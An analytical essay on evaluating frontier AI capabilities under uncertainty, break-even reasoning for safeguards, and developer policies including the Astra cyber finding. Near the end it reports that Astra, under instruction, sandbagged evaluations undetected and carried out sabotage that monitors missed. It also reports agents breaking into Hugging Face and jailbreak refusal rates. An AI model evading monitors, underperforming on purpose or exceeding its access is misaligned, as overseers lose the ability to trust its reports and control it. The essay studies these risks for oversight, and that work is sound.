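METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An assessor can reasonably use such evidence when the main test fails, but here the developer supplied the scores, and a trend is a poor guide to whether one particular model has jumped ahead of it.

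### Newer measurements and messier work

In November 2026, METR published an updated chart with longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also included open-ended work that a program can't score. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

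To interpret the first result, a reader needs to know how many designs the staff judged. The upper bound on the success rate is 26% if none of 10 designs was useful and 3% if none of 100 was. The bound applies only to designs the models produced with METR's instructions and tools.

Company data suggest that time horizons on test tasks are a poor guide to everyday research. *Research acceleration* estimates that OpenAI's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below METR's figures for the leading models of early 2026. Success also varied widely with the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

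Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do. He has a good case against anyone who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of an experienced researcher's work. But METR itself warns against this reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and the people it times are more like new contractors than staff who know the project. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, and the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. An assessor should state the kind of task along with the time horizon, for example "12 hours on self-contained software tasks".

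### A checklist for inconclusive results

Anyone reporting a test that doesn't settle the question should answer these six questions:

1. How large was the sample? Give the number of attempts, separate tasks and people. If 20 attempts were repeats of four tasks, readers need to know both numbers.

2. What is the interval, and what does it leave out? A confidence interval usually ignores choices such as how to count cheating, so give the results under each reasonable choice.

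3. How hard did the testers try to draw out the capability? List the prompts, tools, budget and time. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access for capability testing and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary.

4. How close did the system come to the test's ceiling? Give the difficulty of the hardest tasks, how many there were, and how many the system completed. If it completed most of them, report "at least" that level.

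5. How old is the model? Name the version and the test dates, and say whether the developer has released or is using a more capable one. Changes to the test matter as well. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, its estimates for existing models shifted somewhat, so a comparison between old and new figures may partly reflect the new tasks.

6. Who judged the results, and who could change the report? Hong and colleagues had staff assess the laboratory samples without knowing which group had produced them. Two funders, one of them an AI industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the advisory board but no authority over the design. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to approve the published text, although METR says this didn't alter its conclusions.

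The answer to the last question can determine how much weight a result deserves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff using the company's best internal model also said they were about 12 times as productive, but that figure came from informal polls and interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the assessment on trust, and they know about the removal only because METR had kept the right to disclose it.

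## Deciding on safeguards when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer whose tests are inconclusive still has to decide whether to release a system and what safeguards to use. Preparedness assessments inform that decision by comparing the system with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. These might include constant monitoring, tighter security or limits on who may use the system. When the tests can't show whether the system has reached the threshold, the developer has to choose between risking too few safeguards and risking unnecessary ones.

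### Two burdens of proof

A developer could add safeguards only once someone has shown that the system has the dangerous capability, or add them unless someone has shown that the system lacks it. These rules differ only when the evidence is unclear. For example, if showing either requires 95% confidence, a system with a 30% chance of having the capability would go without safeguards under the first rule and get them under the second.

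Anthropic moved towards the second rule in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It worried that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to warnings well before a model became dangerous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mixes the two rules. OpenAI sets cutoff scores on automated tests to flag models that may have reached a capability threshold. If a model scores below the cutoffs, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action, which is close to the first rule. But OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold.

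### The break-even rule

The earlier calculation for a $5 billion safeguard against an AI accident works for dangerous capabilities too. Let *p* be the probability that the system has the capability, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the loss they would prevent if it does. Adding the safeguards costs *C*, and going without them costs *pL* on average, so they are worth adding when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

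If the safeguards cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, the developer should add them whenever the probability of that loss is above 2%. At 10%, the expected loss without the safeguards is 5, five times their cost.

*L*, the loss that safeguards would avoid if the system has the dangerous capability, is usually much smaller than the total damage from the disaster people have in mind. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose such a disaster would cost $300 billion, a system with the capability but no safeguards has a 5% chance of causing one, and the safeguards would remove two thirds of that risk. *L* is then $10 billion, so safeguards that cost $200 million break even when the probability that the system has the capability is 2%.

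Each burden of proof implies a view about these costs. Waiting to add safeguards until one is 95% sure of a capability makes sense only if the safeguards cost 95% as much as the loss they would prevent. Keeping safeguards until the probability falls to 5% makes sense if they cost 5% as much. If the safeguards cost 1 and the loss would be 50, even the 5% threshold is too lax, because a system with a 4% chance of having the capability would go without safeguards at an average loss of 2, twice what the safeguards cost. The developer would have to be 98% sure that the capability is absent before dropping the safeguards.

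Developers can also adopt some safeguards without adopting all of them. The table splits the same avoidable loss of 50 among three hypothetical measures. Each row shows only what that measure adds to the ones above it.

| Measure | Extra cost | Extra loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all use | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| Limit access to vetted users | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Halt development | 8 | 10 | 80% |

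A developer that puts the probability that its system has a dangerous capability at 3% should monitor the system, and one that puts it at 10% should also limit access. Neither should halt development. People who argue about whether a risk is "high enough to act on" may therefore agree about the risk but have different actions in mind.

### When the range includes the break-even point

If the break-even point falls inside a range of probabilities, the developer can't decide from the range alone, but better tests might help. In the next table, the safeguards again cost 1 and prevent a loss of 50. For simplicity, the true probability is equally likely to be at either end of each range. The last column shows how much the developer would gain, on average, by finding out which end is right before deciding.

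| Range | Midpoint | Worth adding safeguards? | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | 4% | At both ends | 0 |
| 1% to 15% | 8% | Only at the top | 0.25 |
| 0.4% to 2.8% | 1.6% | Only at the top | 0.2 |
| 0.2% to 1% | 0.6% | At neither end | 0 |

In the second row, a developer that has to decide now adds the safeguards, at a cost of 1. If it could first learn which end is right, it would add them only half the time, and the other half it would go without them at an average loss of 0.5. This would lower its average total cost to 0.75, so it should spend up to 0.25 on tests that settle the question.

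More testing is a waste of money in the first row and a good investment in the second, but an executive who saw only the midpoints of 4% and 8% would think both cases equally settled. Testing is worth almost as much in the third row as in the second, even though the third has the lowest midpoint of the three cases in which safeguards might be worthwhile.

While those tests run, it usually makes sense to start with the option that is easier to reverse. A developer can lift restrictions later if the results are reassuring, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

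The break-even point is uncertain too. If the avoidable loss could range from 20 to 100, safeguards that cost 1 break even at a probability between 1% and 5%. Even a narrow estimate of 3% to 4% would leave the decision open. Better capability tests wouldn't help much, and the assessor would learn more by studying how attackers might use the system.

### Whose losses count

The developer pays for the safeguards, but most of the victims of a disaster would be other people. In the $10 billion example, suppose the developer would bear only $1 billion of the loss through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counts only its own money, it will wait to add safeguards until the probability reaches 20%, even though the break-even point for society is 2%. This is a good reason to ask who decides and who can overrule them.

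Safeguards also impose some costs on outsiders. Restrictions that stop criminals from using an AI system to find software flaws can also stop defenders from using it to find and fix them. If the lost defensive work costs as much as the safeguards themselves, *C* doubles and the break-even point rises from 2% to 4%.

One developer's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help from another company's unprotected model. If the avoidable loss were 10 instead of 50, the break-even point would rise from 2% to 10%. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in this situation, but only if it confirms that the situation has arisen, judges that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. Without the last condition, each company could use the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards, and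 all of them would drop safeguards that are worthwhile if everyone keeps them.

### What the developers' policies require

OpenAI tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can recommend treating a threshold as crossed, treating it as not crossed, or doing deeper research, but it has no separate option for a capability that cannot be ruled out.

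The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to state a level of confidence. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance is enough.

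Anthropic requires itself to explain more, in a Risk Report published every three to six months. The report must present its evidence, the risk that remains after safeguards, whether it believes its models have crossed each threshold, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, it must say so even when rival models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

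Anthropic can't say in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and admits that people may disagree about what counts as one.

Anthropic has promised less since February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when all competitors with such a model can make a strong case that theirs are safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to make promises a company won't follow.

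Both companies leave themselves a lot of discretion over outside checks. OpenAI will bring in independent testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must get an external review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. So unless the Trust asks for one, a review isn't required when Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed that threshold, which is when an outside opinion would be most useful.

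Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that a model should trigger the alert before it reaches that level. The gap allows for some error in the tests, but the company still has to judge how wide to make it.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals with uncertainty most directly. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what risk they will accept and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The companies choose the margin themselves and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and Californian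 law, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

| | How it allows for uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treats test results as a lower bound and starts on safeguards when a threshold looks likely | Chief executive or a person they name; the board may reverse |
| Anthropic | Asks for a strong argument and publishes the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and Trust |
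| Google DeepMind | Sets alerts below the dangerous level | The company's internal governance bodies |
| EU code | Requires a safety margin | The company, which reports to the AI Office |

None of the four requires an estimate of the probability that the system has crossed a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company is above or below the break-even point.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

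Anthropic first applied safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. The protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons.

In February 2026, Anthropic looked back on its decisions about safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities it could not rule out. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so nobody can argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either, because answering questions correctly is different from helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous,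 and more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

Adding the safeguards anyway was probably right. Anthropic reports that it could add them at a reasonable cost to the company, so even a small probability of the dangerous capability would have justified them. It is less confident about higher levels of capability, where safeguards might have to withstand the best-equipped government hackers. The break-even rule applies only to safeguards that someone can build, and Anthropic says one company may be unable to meet that standard alone.

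Anthropic now has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could let a well-funded team design new ones without the help of a leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), a report published with the model, Anthropic judges that the model has reached the first threshold but not the second.

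The second judgement makes a fairly small difference to Anthropic's own plans. For a model past the second threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for the first to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. Extending the classifiers is fairly cheap, so the break-even probability for doing so should be low. But Anthropic's recommendations for the industry get much stricter at the second threshold, and include security that can resist well-resourced attackers. Wrongly judging that a model has not reached the second threshold would therefore do the most harm if governments or other companies relied on that judgement.

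The thresholds can also change. Anthropic revised the second one in May 2026 to describe the threat more accurately, and revised the one for automated AI research in July. These revisions may well be improvements, but a reader who compares "not reached" in two system cards has to check that both refer to the same version of the threshold.

Anthropic has handled uncertainty about automated research differently. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that it was becoming harder to rule this out and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed to write a case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published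 one for Opus 4.6, so it mattered less whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's two findings on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

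OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and preliminary internal tests from the previous few days, but includes no scores or probability. OpenAI had reached the conclusion only the night before. It promised that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test the model.

In response to the finding, OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Many Astra projects were still on hold at that point. The paper also describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, but OpenAI later linked that pause to a separate incident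 in which its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. So only some of the disruption resulted from the finding that a dangerous capability couldn't be ruled out.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives much more evidence than the August announcement:

- Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws.
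- Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, and used two unknown flaws that it discovered along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

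This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands. It falls a little short of the written definition, which refers to *many* critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge that this ability would carry over to other systems. Its framework allows this kind of overall judgement, and this one seems reasonable, since browsers are among the most heavily defended software in ordinary use. But OpenAI didn't say how sure it was, and the evidence it described for the capability came from its own evaluation, including the experts' work, rather than from the outside bodies it had mentioned in August.

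OpenAI released Astra two days later with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* describes many safeguards and concludes that they reduce the risk enough for release, but it doesn't cite a written standard that outsiders could check them against. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August. A developer that decides which safeguards are enough while preparing a release will struggle to convince others that it set the standard impartially.

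### Safety cases and how sure they are

Once a developer accepts that a model is or may be dangerous, it has to argue that releasing it is safe anyway. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind. It splits a main claim, such as "criminals cannot use this model to cause severe harm", into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Google DeepMind requires them for external releases, one for each dangerous capability level the model has reached.

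OpenAI's Safeguards Reports are similar. To argue that malicious users can't cause severe harm, OpenAI can claim that they can't get the model to help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. In one test used as evidence for the first claim, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, leaving 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch. Its predecessor refused 59%.

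To quantify confidence in such a case, an assessor needs to know how the claims support one another. Suppose three layers of protection each have a 10% chance of failing against a skilled attacker. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that one common problem defeats all of them, the total rises to about 2.1%, roughly twenty times as high. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the common problem, so improving any single layer would barely reduce it.

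Several of OpenAI's safeguards for Astra may share a weakness because they depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

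OpenAI stresses that these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than its predecessor without such instructions. Even so, the finding weakens two parts of a safety case, because the monitors might miss dangerous behaviour and a low score on a capability test might mean that the model was hiding its ability. Developers that rely on tests to rule out a capability in future models will first have to show that the tests measured the model's full ability.

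Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, tried to quantify how confident one can be in a safety case. They note that safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim, though the evidence rarely supports a firm answer. They examined a case claiming that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks, using Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. They found it difficult to produce a credible number for their confidence, but the attempt was useful because it exposed weaknesses in the argument. They also suggest ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and to explain the remaining doubt to executives.

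Assessors may not need a precise number to make this decision. If they can't agree whether their confidence is 70% or 90%, they can still agree that it is below the 98% needed to drop the safeguards.

### Whether "cannot rule out" stops meaning anything

Critics can fairly object that if a developer says of every new model that it can't rule out a danger, people will stop paying attention. Like a developer's silence, the finding gives outsiders little information if harmless models usually get it too. If a developer reports "cannot rule out" for every dangerous model and 95% of harmless ones, an outsider who thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate only to 10.5% after seeing the report.

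Anthropic partly concedes the point. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case. A developer may also lose interest in better tests once the safeguards are in place, because the results are unlikely to change what it has to do next.

But safeguards work whether or not anyone finds the announcement informative. Suppose 100 models each have a 10% chance of having the capability, and safeguarding a model means a certain loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 50 if the model is dangerous. Safeguarding all of them loses 100. Waiting for proof that arrives only after the damage loses 500 on average, because about ten of the models are dangerous. The cautious policy loses a fifth as much, even though about 90 of its 100 precautions turn out to be unnecessary. So a long list of false alarms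 doesn't show that the policy was wrong, at least when the loss from safeguards is small compared with the harm.

Even if this reply is right about the safeguards, the critics can also be right, because they are mostly complaining that the information is inconclusive. In the same example, a test that correctly cleared 60 of the 90 harmless models would save 60 of the 100 spent on safeguards. The longer a finding stays unresolved, the more of these savings the developer loses, and the more legitimate users the safeguards inconvenience.

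A "cannot rule out" finding can give a developer time to reach a definite judgement. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra first and replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite judgement 25 days later. Anthropic's uncertainty about biological weapons was much harder to resolve. Nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still described the evidence as ambiguous, partly because laboratory trials take longer than building a new model.

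A developer can keep a cannot-rule-out finding informative by giving it a probability, a deadline and a consequence. With invented figures, OpenAI's August announcement might have included this:

> We think there is a 20% to 70% chance that this model meets our Critical threshold for cyberattacks. We are adding monitoring and access limits today because they would be justified at any probability above 3%. Halting all development would be justified only above about 80%, so smaller experiments will continue under the new security rules. Experts will test the model against a well-protected browser and operating system by 1 September. If the model can't build a working attack on either, we expect to lower our estimate to between 5% and 20%, keep the monitoring, and reopen the projects we have paused. An outside laboratory will repeat the tests and publish its own conclusion.

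A critic could dispute the 3%, propose a harder test, or check on 1 September whether the company had done what it promised.
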